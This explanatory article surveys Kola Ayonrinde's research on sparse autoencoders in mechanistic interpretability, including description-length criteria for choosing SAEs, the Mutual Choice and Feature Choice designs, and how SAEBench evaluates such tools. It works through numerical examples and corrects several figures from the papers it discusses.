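# Kola Ayonrinde on interpretability as compression and the theory of sparse autoencoders

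## Kola Ayonrinde's work and the tool it studies

Kola Ayonrinde is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs by studying the numbers they compute internally. Most of Ayonrinde's technical papers concern the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to break a larger network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Much of the work treats explanation as a kind of compression, so a good explanation of what a network is doing should be both accurate and short.

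Ayonrinde published a blog post on SAEs on 3 November 2023, when the method was new to most of the field. A month earlier, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic had used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In summer 2024 Ayonrinde joined MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. The main result was *Interpretability as Compression*, an October 2024 paper by Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey. The paper proposes choosing SAEs by the length of the descriptions they give. Pearce, another MATS fellow, is equal first author with Ayonrinde. Sharkey, of Apollo Research, mentored the project with Jan Kulveit, according to the paper's forum version.

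Ayonrinde wrote two pieces alone in 2024. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* introduces two new SAE designs. The forum post *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* argues that an ordinary SAE can allow two different explanations of the same activity, with no basis for choosing between them. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists fifteen authors for SAEBench, including Ayonrinde. SAEBench is a set of tests for SAEs that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom share first authorship.

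In 2025 Ayonrinde's work turned to philosophy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) examine what an explanation of a network is in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and what makes one good in a companion paper. The first paper gives Ayonrinde's affiliation as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that lists the paper among its own research. Ayonrinde is the sole author of a position paper from the same year, *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*. The most recent work is a 2026 post in which Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey present the J++ Lens, a tool for reading words from a model's internal activity. The byline gives Lindsey's affiliation as Anthropic but only an email address for Ayonrinde.

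### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation, a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which Ayonrinde trained the new SAE designs, each activation has 768 numbers. The obvious way to explain an activation would be to look at each number, or neuron, separately and find what makes it increase.

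This mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. If a neuron is highly active on both French text and dates, a high value doesn't show which is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a likely cause called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later compared features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit and then find.

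Only 768 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space of 768 dimensions, so any further feature stored in superposition has to overlap with some of the others, and its presence then looks a little like theirs. This does little harm as long as few features are present at a time. In 2022, Sharkey and two co-authors proposed in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that if features are rarely active, sparse coding might recover them. Sparse coding is an older family of methods that describe data as a sum of a few items from a large collection.

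### One activation through an SAE

A very small example shows the steps. Suppose that an activation has three numbers, x = (3, 0.1, 2), and that a trained SAE has five features, each of them a direction of length one in the same space:

- French text: (1, 0, 0)
- legal language: (0, 1, 0)
- dates: (0, 0, 1)
- recipes: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- computer code: (0, 0.6, −0.8)

The encoder first gives each feature a score for how well the activation matches it. A real encoder has its own learned weights, but in this example it can multiply the activation by each direction, number by number, and add up the results. The scores are 3 for French text, 0.1 for legal language, 2 for dates, 1.88 for recipes and −1.54 for computer code. Recipes score high because of the overlap problem. The recipes direction points partly the same way as the French one, so French text raises the recipes score too.

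Next, a sparsifying function sets most of the scores to zero. The common choice is the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. Here it would leave four features active, including the spurious one. Another choice is TopK, which keeps only the k highest scores. With k = 2, it keeps French text at 3 and dates at 2, so the feature activations are z = (3, 0, 2, 0, 0).

The decoder then rebuilds the original by multiplying each direction by its feature activation and adding the results. Three times the French text direction plus two times the dates direction gives the reconstruction, x̂ = (3, 0, 2). It misses the true activation by 0.1 in the second coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. In return, a person who knows what the features stand for can read the activation as "French text, and a date".

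Ayonrinde writes the encoder and sparsifying function as z = σ(Enc(x)) and the decoder as x̂ = Dec(z). Real SAEs differ from the toy mainly in size. Those Ayonrinde trained on GPT-2 small have 4 to 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers, which is up to about 24,600 features.

### What the training rewards

Nobody picks the directions by hand. The encoder and decoder start with poor weights, and training adjusts them over many activations so as to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the SAE is doing:

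loss = |x − x̂|² + λ₁ · sparsity(z) + λ₂ · auxiliary(x, z, x̂)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and it pushes the SAE to keep the information in the activation.

The second term penalizes the use of features. Ideally it would count the active ones, but a count changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the feature activations, which is 3 + 2 = 5 in the example. The constant λ₁ weights this penalty against the error. Activating "legal language" at 0.1 would remove the last 0.01 of error and add 0.1 times λ₁ to the second term. This lowers the sum of the two terms if λ₁ is 0.05 but raises it if λ₁ is 0.2.

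The substitute penalty also makes activations too small, an effect known as activation shrinkage. With λ₁ at 0.2, lowering the French activation from 3 to 2.9 adds 0.01 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the loss improves even though the reconstruction is worse. TopK avoids this because k already sets how many features are active, so the penalty term can be dropped.

The optional third term deals with features that have stopped activating. A feature that rarely activates gets few updates in training, so it improves little and activates even less. In the version that Leo Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the SAE uses only these idle features to reconstruct whatever its main reconstruction missed. The loss includes the error of this second reconstruction, so training updates the idle features too. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the number of idle features.

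### Terms that recur

Five terms come up throughout the literature on SAEs.

- The dictionary is the full set of an SAE's features, and its size is the SAE's width. Joseph Bloom's open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has a dictionary of 25,000 features.
- L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In Bloom's SAE it is 65, so a typical token uses about one feature in 400.
- Feature splitting is the replacement of one feature by several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues saw a single feature for mathematical terminology in a small SAE give way to separate ones for quantifiers, category theory and so on in larger SAEs.
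- A dead feature is one that never, or almost never, activates. In an SAE with 34 million features that Adly Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024, 64.7% were dead, or about 22 million.
- Automated labelling, often called AutoInterp, is the use of a language model to write a description of what each feature stands for. Given a feature's strongest passages, all of them clauses from contracts, the model might write "legal language".

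Training an SAE produces only directions and numbers, so labelling the features is a separate job. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* therefore splits the work into a mathematical phase, in which the SAE turns an activation into feature activations, and a semantic phase, in which the labels turn those into statements in English. A fault in either phase spoils the explanation. Even a perfect explanation would cover only what is present at one layer, not how the network computes with it.

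SAEs remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as a valuable tool and reports a new variant. A month earlier, in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company wrote that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves".

### Sparsity as a stand-in for understanding

Researchers want an SAE to produce features that people can understand. The loss has no term for this, and it would be hard to add one. Training requires information about how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, and a person's judgment that a feature makes sense doesn't provide that. These judgments are also slow to collect. Ayonrinde trained each SAE for up to 10,000 steps, and rating 25,000 features after every step would take 250 million ratings. A language model can rate features faster, but it may be unreliable, and its scores don't show which way to move the weights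 either. So researchers rate features after training, if at all, and during training they aim for a low L0 and hope that the features will be understandable.

There are decent reasons for the hope. A person can keep only a few things in mind, so a description in 65 parts is easier to take in than one in 768. Sparsity also makes superposition workable for the network. The forum version of the compression paper cites a result from the statistics of sparse models, by which a TopK method will in the limit identify exactly the right set of active features, provided that the true features are sparse and combine by simple addition and that a further technical condition holds. It is uncertain whether a language model's features are like that, and Ayonrinde and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the features an SAE finds are the true ones.

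Minimizing L0 can favor redundant features. In the example above, the activation needed two features, French text and dates. Adding a sixth feature that points along (3, 0, 2), which one might label "dates in French text", allows the same reconstruction with only one. This halves L0 without changing the error, but it reveals nothing new, because the added feature only repeats a combination that the old ones already expressed. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in practice when an SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Some splitting is useful, as with the mathematical terms, where the narrower features correspond to real distinctions, but L0 does not measure whether a split is useful or redundant.

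Taken to the limit, this produces a dictionary with one entry for every activation the model could produce. Bloom's SAEs train on passages of 128 tokens, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so the dictionary would need 50,257 to the power of 128 entries, a number with about 600 digits. Each activation would use only its own feature, so L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect. This would be the best possible SAE by both of the usual measures, but it would be worthless as an explanation because its features would only identify which activation had occurred.

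No one would build such a thing, because researchers fix the width before they train. But they need some way to choose that width, and a larger dictionary always scores better on both error and L0.

Much of Ayonrinde's work starts from this gap between what SAEs optimise and what people want from them. One question is how to measure the simplicity of an explanation, since counting its active parts can be very misleading. Another is how an SAE should divide a limited number of active features among tokens, some of which are harder to reconstruct than others. The philosophical papers are about what makes an explanation of a network good.

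## Judging explanations by description length instead of sparsity

Suppose someone wants to send a friend the activations that a language model computed on a long text, and the friend will accept reconstructions whose error stays below an agreed limit. The sender could train an SAE, send the decoder once, and then send only the feature activations for each token. For the toy activation in the previous section, the message would be "feature 1 at 3, feature 3 at 2", and the decoder would turn this back into (3, 0, 2).

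Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the feature activations and the decoder together as an explanation of the original activations. The description length (DL) of this explanation is the number of bits it takes to send both parts:

DL = bits for the feature activations + bits for the decoder

They propose fixing the error limit, ε, and choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that stay within it. They call this the MDL-SAE, after minimal description length, an established statistical principle that applies Occam's razor to choosing between models. The limit can apply to the reconstruction error, or to how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its real activations.

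L0 counts only how many features are active. Description length also includes the bits the sender needs to specify which features those are, and this number grows with the size of the dictionary.

### Why a zip file is not an explanation

A short message can still be useless as an explanation. A zip file is shorter than the text inside it, but nobody can read it, because the meaning of each byte depends on the bytes around it. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder could compress activations further than an SAE does, with the same drawback. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity:

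e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + e(z₃) + …

Here z₁ is the activation of feature 1 alone, and e(z₁) is its explanation. People must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of the whole must be the sum of the features' explanations. In English, adding means joining phrases, so "French text" and "a date" give "French text, and a date". In the decoder, it means adding vectors, which an ordinary SAE already does.

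The argument for requiring features to have separate meanings is that people can't keep track of many interactions. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and far more sets of three or four. If the meaning of one feature depended on which others were active, nobody could check all the cases. Separate meanings also help with experiments, because a researcher who increases one feature's activation to see how the model's output changes can interpret the result without first looking at the other features.

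One objection is that relations between features also carry meaning. A picture of a red triangle and a blue square contains the same four features (red, blue, triangle and square) as a picture of a blue triangle and a red square, so adding up the explanations of those four features doesn't distinguish the pictures. Adding a "red triangle" feature would fix this case, but fixing all such cases this way would require a dictionary with a feature for every combination.

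Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for one kind of relation, a tree in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. A person can then read each tree as a unit. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Their measure, which they apply to whole models, counts the bits needed to describe both the parts and how they connect. Ayonrinde is a co-author and so partly concedes the objection, since this measure treats relations as part of the explanation and includes them in its length.

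### The arithmetic for GPT-2

To send one active feature, the sender has to name it and give its value. Naming one item out of D takes log₂ D bits, since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ items. If the value takes B bits, then L0 active features take at most

DL ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

This is an upper bound because a more efficient code could use fewer bits, for example by giving common features shorter names. The friend also doesn't need the order of the 65 features, and leaving it out would save up to about 300 bits. The formula covers only the feature activations, not the decoder.

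Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the description length for Bloom's GPT-2 SAE, which has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, using 7 bits per value. Identifying each active feature takes log₂ 25,000, or about 14.6 bits, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activation takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the dictionary from the end of the previous section, which has one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens.

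That last figure doesn't follow from the formula. The base-2 logarithm of 50,257^128 is about 1,999, and L0 is 1, so the description length should be 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The published number is 7 × 1,999. When a reader of Ayonrinde and colleagues' forum version asked about this, a co-author confirmed the multiplication and added that even 1,999 bits would exceed the SAE's 1,405.

| What the sender uses | Paper's figure (bits per token) | By the formula |
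|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAE | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible input | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The SAE still has the shortest description, but its advantage over the one-entry-per-input dictionary falls from a factor of ten to about 1.4. That dictionary also now has a shorter description than the raw activations, whereas in the paper it had the longest of the three. The SAE gets some of its advantage by capturing only about 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods reproduce them exactly, a difference the paper acknowledges.

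### The cost of the dictionary

The paper leaves the decoder out of the calculation because the friend receives it only once, so over enough tokens it adds a negligible number of bits per token. This works for a decoder of fixed size. The model page *GPT2 Small SAEs*, by jbloom, lists 300 million training tokens for Bloom's SAEs. At 7 bits per number, the decoder takes about 134 million bits, which is less than half a bit per token.

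Leaving out the bits needed to send the decoder doesn't work for a dictionary that grows with the data. Consider a dictionary with an entry for each of the 300 million training tokens. Identifying an entry takes about 28 bits and its value takes 7, so the formula gives 35 bits per token, forty times better than the SAE. But each entry is a full activation of 5,376 bits, and there is one for every token, so the true total is about 5,411 bits per token, slightly worse than sending the raw activations. Description length therefore counts against memorizing the data only if it includes the decoder. Checking the error on new text would also rule out this dictionary, because it has no entries for activations outside its training data.

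In May 2023, six researchers at Anthropic suggested an earlier version of the idea that did count both parts. They defined features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", factored the activations into a sparse code and a dictionary, and added up the information needed to represent each. On synthetic data with a known number of features, plots of error against total information showed a "bounce" where the dictionary size matched that number. The researchers wrote that such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

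For language models, the evidence available that year suggested the opposite. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no "bump" or "knee" to mark a correct decomposition. The conflict is weak because the experiment varied the sparsity penalty and measured L0, not description length.

### Choosing an SAE for handwritten digits

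Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a minimum in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set the error limit.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that meet it.
3. Round the feature activations more and more coarsely until the error would pass the limit. This gives the precision that the values need.
4. Calculate the entropy of each feature and add up the results.
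5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to send a value when common values get short codes. For a feature that is on with probability p and otherwise off, the entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A feature that is nearly always off takes close to zero bits on average, so entropy is a more exact measure than the upper bound used for GPT-2.

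About 5 bits per nonzero value were enough to keep the mean squared error within the limit of 0.0150. Rounding to that precision changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied among the SAEs. These were BatchTopK SAEs, which the next section explains.

In narrow SAEs with many active features, most of the bits encoded the features' values, and the description length grew in proportion to L0. The features looked like small fragments of digits. In wide SAEs with few active features, most of the bits identified which features were active, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the training set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

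This is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting and nothing about them was built into the procedure. But they were judged more interpretable by looking at a sample of features, without ratings from people or predictions about new cases. The SAEs also described images, not the activations of a network. And MNIST is small enough that the bits needed to describe the decoder matter. With 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, a dictionary of 1,000 features at 5 bits per number would add about 65 bits to each image. Including those bits would favor narrower SAEs and could move the minimum.

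The researchers also noticed that dead features became more common at about the width where the description length began to rise. They did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds elsewhere, counting dead features might be an easy way to find the right width.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

Lowering L0 can reward redundant features, such as "dates in French text" in the previous section. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to show when description length avoids this. In it, two features, A and B, are either on or off, and each is on for 10% of tokens. An SAE can represent them with two features and add the two directions when both are present, or with three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The reconstruction is the same either way.

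| How often A and B occur together | L0: two features | L0: three features | Bits: two features | Bits: three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

Splitting always lowers L0, but at these frequencies it shortens the description only if A and B coincide on more than about 2.5% of tokens. When they are independent, they coincide on only 1%, and the combined feature takes more bits to encode than it saves.

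The difference comes from independent additivity, which requires the sender to code each feature separately. The two-feature description therefore takes 0.938 bits however closely A and B are linked. A joint code that used the link would need about 0.595 bits in the second case with either dictionary, because both dictionaries carry the same information. In effect, description length favors features that are close to statistically independent.

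That isn't the same as having each feature stand for one concept. "San" and "Francisco" can reasonably share a feature. Thunder and lightning also tend to appear together, but a person would want a separate feature for each, and a short enough description might use one feature for both.

### Animals and birds

Every bird is an animal, so a "bird" feature and an "animal" feature would both be on whenever the text mentions a bird. A conventional SAE can lower its L0 by instead learning "bird" and "animal that is not a bird", which are never on together. This leaves no feature for animals in general.

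With the tree structure, the sender first says whether "animal" is on and, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of "animal" and "bird", the description length is H(p_A) + p_A · H(p_B / p_A), compared with H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B) for the conventional SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the tree always takes fewer bits.

The saving can be tiny. If animals appear on 10% of tokens and birds on 5%, the tree takes 0.569 bits and the conventional SAE 0.573. The tree saves more compared with sending "animal" and "bird" as separate features without a tree, which would take 0.755 bits. The tree therefore lets an SAE keep a general "animal" feature without using more bits than the conventional SAE.

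The tree has a higher L0 than the conventional SAE because two features are on for every bird. In the example, its L0 is p_A + p_B = 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the conventional SAE. The paper instead gives the tree's L0 as p_A plus the probability of "bird" given "animal", which would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. But L0 can't exceed 0.2 here, because at most two features are on for at most 10% of tokens. This error doesn't affect the paper's point that minimizing L0 would never lead to the tree, while minimizing description length could. Using the tree would require an encoder and decoder with the same hierarchy built in, and the paper proposes such designs but doesn't train one.

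### What happens when L0 is too low

Later work has strengthened the case against treating low L0 as good in itself. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from known features so they could check what an SAE had learned. In one set, five features were each on 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct answer but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from that answer. One of the five features tended to occur with each of the others, and the SAE's versions of the other four each included a component of it. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too. In a language model, this could put a trace of "not Harry Potter" into a feature for French poetry.

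This is because wrong features can give a better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs restricted to an L0 of 5 on a larger set with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88, while the one with the mixed features that training produced had an error of 2.73. Setting the L0 too low affected every feature, whereas setting it too high damaged some but left many correct.

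In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) work out when merging concepts into one feature lowers an SAE's error. In their toy model, a feature that stands for one concept removes one unit of error when it is active, while a feature that merges two concepts removes two units if both are present. If the SAE has room for two features but the data contain three concepts, merging concept i into the feature for concept j lowers the error when j occurs with i more often than without it. This can happen even if the concepts are uncorrelated, for example if i is present 60% of the time regardless of j. They measure the length of an explanation by L0, not bits, but their general conclusion holds for bits too. Requiring each feature to stand for one concept can never shorten the best description, and it may lengthen it.

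Description length does not reliably prevent the mistake either. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a set of 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, an SAE with mixed features had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct features. By the GPT-2 formula, with 7 bits per value, an L0 of 4 takes about 45 bits and an L0 of 5 about 57. If the error limit were 0.45, the mixed SAE would pass, and the procedure would choose it over the correct SAE at an L0 of 5 because its description is shorter. A much stricter limit would exclude the mixed SAE, but the 2024 paper leaves the choice of limit to the researcher.

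Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a related criticism, that description length can't be used to select an L0 for a given width because the comparison requires SAEs with nearly equal error. At a fixed width, lowering L0 usually shortens the description and raises the error, so minimizing description length selects the lowest L0 that the error limit allows. Their results suggest this matters for real models. In SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, known properties of text were easiest to detect from a few features when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. At 7 bits per value, an SAE of this width takes 2,200 bits per token with an L0 of 100 and 4,400 with an L0 of 200, so minimizing description length would select 200 only if the error limit ruled out 100.

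A commenter on the forum version asked whether one SAE might be better under a loose limit and another under a strict one. An author expected so, at least when all features use the same precision, but had not tested this rigorously.

### Use on language models

Nobody seems to have published a language-model SAE selected or trained by description length. The GPT-2 figures describe an existing SAE, and the only selection experiment used MNIST. One likely reason is the compute required, since the procedure needs many trained SAEs with matching error. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding entropy to the training loss, which would avoid the search. Entropy calculated from rounded values doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so this would need an approximation.

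*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) applies a similar idea to dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. It adds a penalty based on the largest coefficient of each dictionary entry and interprets this penalty as the description length of the model. It interprets the sparsity penalty and the reconstruction error together as the description length of the data. In *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, Ayonrinde also proposed using description length to choose between explanations that tie on L0 and error.

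The evidence is mixed on whether better compression makes features easier to understand. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares two ways of getting SAEs of several sizes from one dictionary. Nested SAEs, which are trained so that parts of the dictionary also work as smaller SAEs, reconstructed activations better, but ordinary SAEs cut down to smaller sizes were more interpretable.

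Gauderis and colleagues account for this problem in their theory by separating the complexity of describing a model's parts from the complexity of relating those parts to human concepts. Compression reduces the first and can increase the second. They prove that compression improves the explanation overall if the code gives shorter descriptions to the parts that people find easier to interpret. Designing such a code would require knowing in advance what people find easy to interpret, which sparsity and description length were both meant to approximate.

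## Sharing active features among tokens, and how the tools perform

L0 is the average number of active features per token, so two SAEs with an L0 of 65 can distribute those features very differently. One may activate 65 features on every token, while the other activates 10 on tokens that are easy to reconstruct and 120 on hard ones. A TopK SAE always keeps exactly k features per token. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) proposes two rules that let the number vary between tokens.

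The paper treats the problem as one of allocating a limited number of matches, where a match means that a feature is active on a token. With B tokens in a training batch and F features in the dictionary, there are B × F possible matches. The SAE may keep only M of them, and it should keep the M that give the best reconstruction.

### Three ways to spend six matches

Suppose that an encoder gives these scores to three tokens:

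| Token | French text | Legal language | Dates | Recipes | Computer code | Place names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lyon | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| lease | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

TopK keeps the k highest scores in each row, Feature Choice keeps the m highest in each column, and Mutual Choice keeps the M highest anywhere in the table. With a budget of six matches, k is 2 and m is 1.

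| Rule | the | Lyon | lease | Sum of kept scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | legal, code | places, French | legal, dates | 19.2 |
| Feature Choice | code | places, French, recipes | legal, dates | 20.5 |
| Mutual Choice | none | places, French, recipes | legal, dates, places | 21.5 |

TopK uses a third of the budget on "the", where no feature scores above 0.9, and drops the recipes feature on "Lyon", where it scores 2.2. If the recipes feature went unmatched in every batch, it would get no training and would die. Feature Choice prevents this by matching every feature to at least one token. Mutual Choice keeps the largest total score but leaves the code feature unused.

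Under both new rules, the features a token gets depend on the rest of the batch. "Lease" would lose its place-names feature if the batch also contained a token with stronger scores. Ayonrinde suggests replacing the comparison across the batch with a fixed threshold when analyzing a single text.

### The assumption that bigger is more important

Even this small table has 18,564 possible choices of six cells, and a real batch has too many to try them all. The three rules avoid the search by using what Ayonrinde calls the monotonic importance heuristic, the assumption that larger activations contribute more to the reconstruction.

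The argument for it is that a feature with a tiny activation can't affect the error much. Every decoder direction has length one, so a feature's activation equals the size of what it adds to the reconstruction. If e is the part of the model's activation that the SAE misses, removing a feature with activation ε changes the squared error by at most 2ε|e| + ε². The paper gives the bound as ε|e|, which can't be right, since it would be zero for a perfect reconstruction. The argument still holds with the corrected bound.

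Ayonrinde acknowledges that a feature with a small effect on the error may still have a large effect on the model. Features may also have different natural scales. If the code feature never scores above 1, even on code, while place names often reach 5, Mutual Choice will tend to select place names over code. TopK has the same weakness within each token. Feature Choice is less affected because it compares a feature's scores only with one another. The JumpReLU SAE, another design, learns a separate threshold for each feature, so it also avoids comparing features with different scales.

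### Quotas that follow Zipf's law

Feature Choice needs a quota for each feature. Equal quotas are the simplest option, but features in trained SAEs are far from equally common. Ayonrinde counted how often each feature was active in SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released, ranked the features by frequency, and found that the counts closely followed a Zipf curve (R² = 0.982):

mᵢ ∝ 1 / (i + β)^α

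Here i is the feature's rank. For GPT-2 the fit gave α of about 1 and β of about 6.8, so the most common feature is active about 14 times as often as the 100th and 1,300 times as often as the 10,000th. Word frequencies in written English follow a curve of the same form, with β at 2.7. Ayonrinde speculates that features behave like words because they are the units of meaning in the model's computation. He also suggests that features which happen to be common early in training may get more updates, become more useful and so grow more common still. If so, part of the curve would come from the way SAEs learn.

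Beyond about rank 20,000, features were active less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde calls a feature "dying" if it is among the rarest 25% and less than 60% as common as the curve predicts for its rank. Ayonrinde adds a second loss, aux_zipf_loss, to Gao and colleagues' loss for dead features. It trains dying features in the same way, before they stop activating.

The SAE first learns under Mutual Choice, with both auxiliary losses. An optional second phase fine-tunes it under Feature Choice, with Zipf quotas and no auxiliary losses. A summary table in the paper lists Feature Choice as requiring no auxiliary losses, which is true only of the second phase.

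### Results on GPT-2

Ayonrinde trained the SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the activation and 0.8% of features active. The main metric was loss recovered, which measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. If the prediction loss is 3.0 with the real activations, 3.3 with the reconstructions and 9.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 5.7 of the 6.0 difference between zeros and the real activations, or 95%.

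Both new designs recovered more loss than TopK and ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity. Zipf quotas beat equal quotas by more than 10% in loss recovered, which is good evidence that equal quotas are a poor fit. The number of features per token varied, and its distribution had two peaks. The lower peak came from the marker that opens each text. The marker's activation is identical every time, so one feature should be enough, but the SAE used about ten.

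These runs were short: each SAE was trained for 10,000 steps of 1,536 tokens, or about 15 million tokens, compared with 500 million for each SAE in the later SAEBench study. The Feature Choice SAEs also had a second training phase that the TopK baseline lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quotas. The paper lists automated labelling among its evaluations but reports no scores from it, so its only evidence for the designs is the results on reconstruction and dead features.

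### The claim of no dead features

The paper reports that Feature Choice SAEs had no dead features at 16 million and 34 million features. For comparison, it cites dead-feature rates of 64.7% for the 34-million-feature SAE of Templeton and colleagues and 7% for the 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues, though those SAEs were trained on other models. At about 6,000 features, the only size at which the table covers every design, TopK has no dead features either.

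The paper's experimental setup goes up to 24,576 features, about 650 times fewer than 16 million. Guaranteeing that every feature is active in every batch at the larger size would require much larger batches. At an L0 of about 200 (0.8% of the features in the setup's widest SAE), a batch of 1,536 tokens has about 307,000 feature-token matches, so at least 98% of 16 million features would be inactive in that batch.

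Activating all the features in one batch would take at least 80,000 tokens with equal quotas. With Zipf quotas it would take about 1.2 million, because common features use up most of the matches and the paper's algorithm rounds any quota below one down to zero. Keeping 0.8% of features active instead would mean 128,000 active features per token, while an activation in GPT-2 has only 768 numbers. The larger runs may well have had no dead features by the usual test, which counts a feature as dead if it doesn't activate in 10 million tokens, but the paper doesn't explain how those runs were possible.

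A quota also can't make a feature meaningful. In the toy example, Feature Choice activates "computer code" on the word "the", because 0.8 is the highest score in that column. The feature counts as alive, but the explanation would mislead a reader.

### BatchTopK

Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda posted a nearly identical design, BatchTopK, in July 2024, more than three months before Ayonrinde's paper. BatchTopK also keeps the highest scores across a whole batch. Ayonrinde describes the work as concurrent and "closely analogous" to Mutual Choice, except that BatchTopK does nothing about underused features.

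Later researchers tested Mutual Choice in the form of BatchTopK. The best independent evidence on it comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which cites Feature Choice but doesn't evaluate it. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered more loss than any of the six other designs, with TopK second. Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well. Sharing features unevenly among tokens seems to improve reconstruction, mainly when few features are active.

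### Whether better reconstruction makes a better SAE

SAEBench was built to find out whether gains like this matter in practice. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They then ran eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstructions |
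| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a feature's label which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays off because a narrower one has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
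| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's features harms the detection of that class alone |

Scores for sparsity and error did not reliably predict the other scores. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries. The smallest must reconstruct the activation by itself, and so must each larger one that contains it. This helps keep general features general. Matryoshka SAEs recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight evaluations at typical L0 values.

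Absorption, the problem illustrated with birds and animals in the previous section, got worse in most designs as the dictionary grew but barely changed in Matryoshka SAEs. This supports Ayonrinde's earlier argument that low L0 favors the wrong features, and it is a reason not to judge Mutual Choice and Feature Choice by reconstruction alone.

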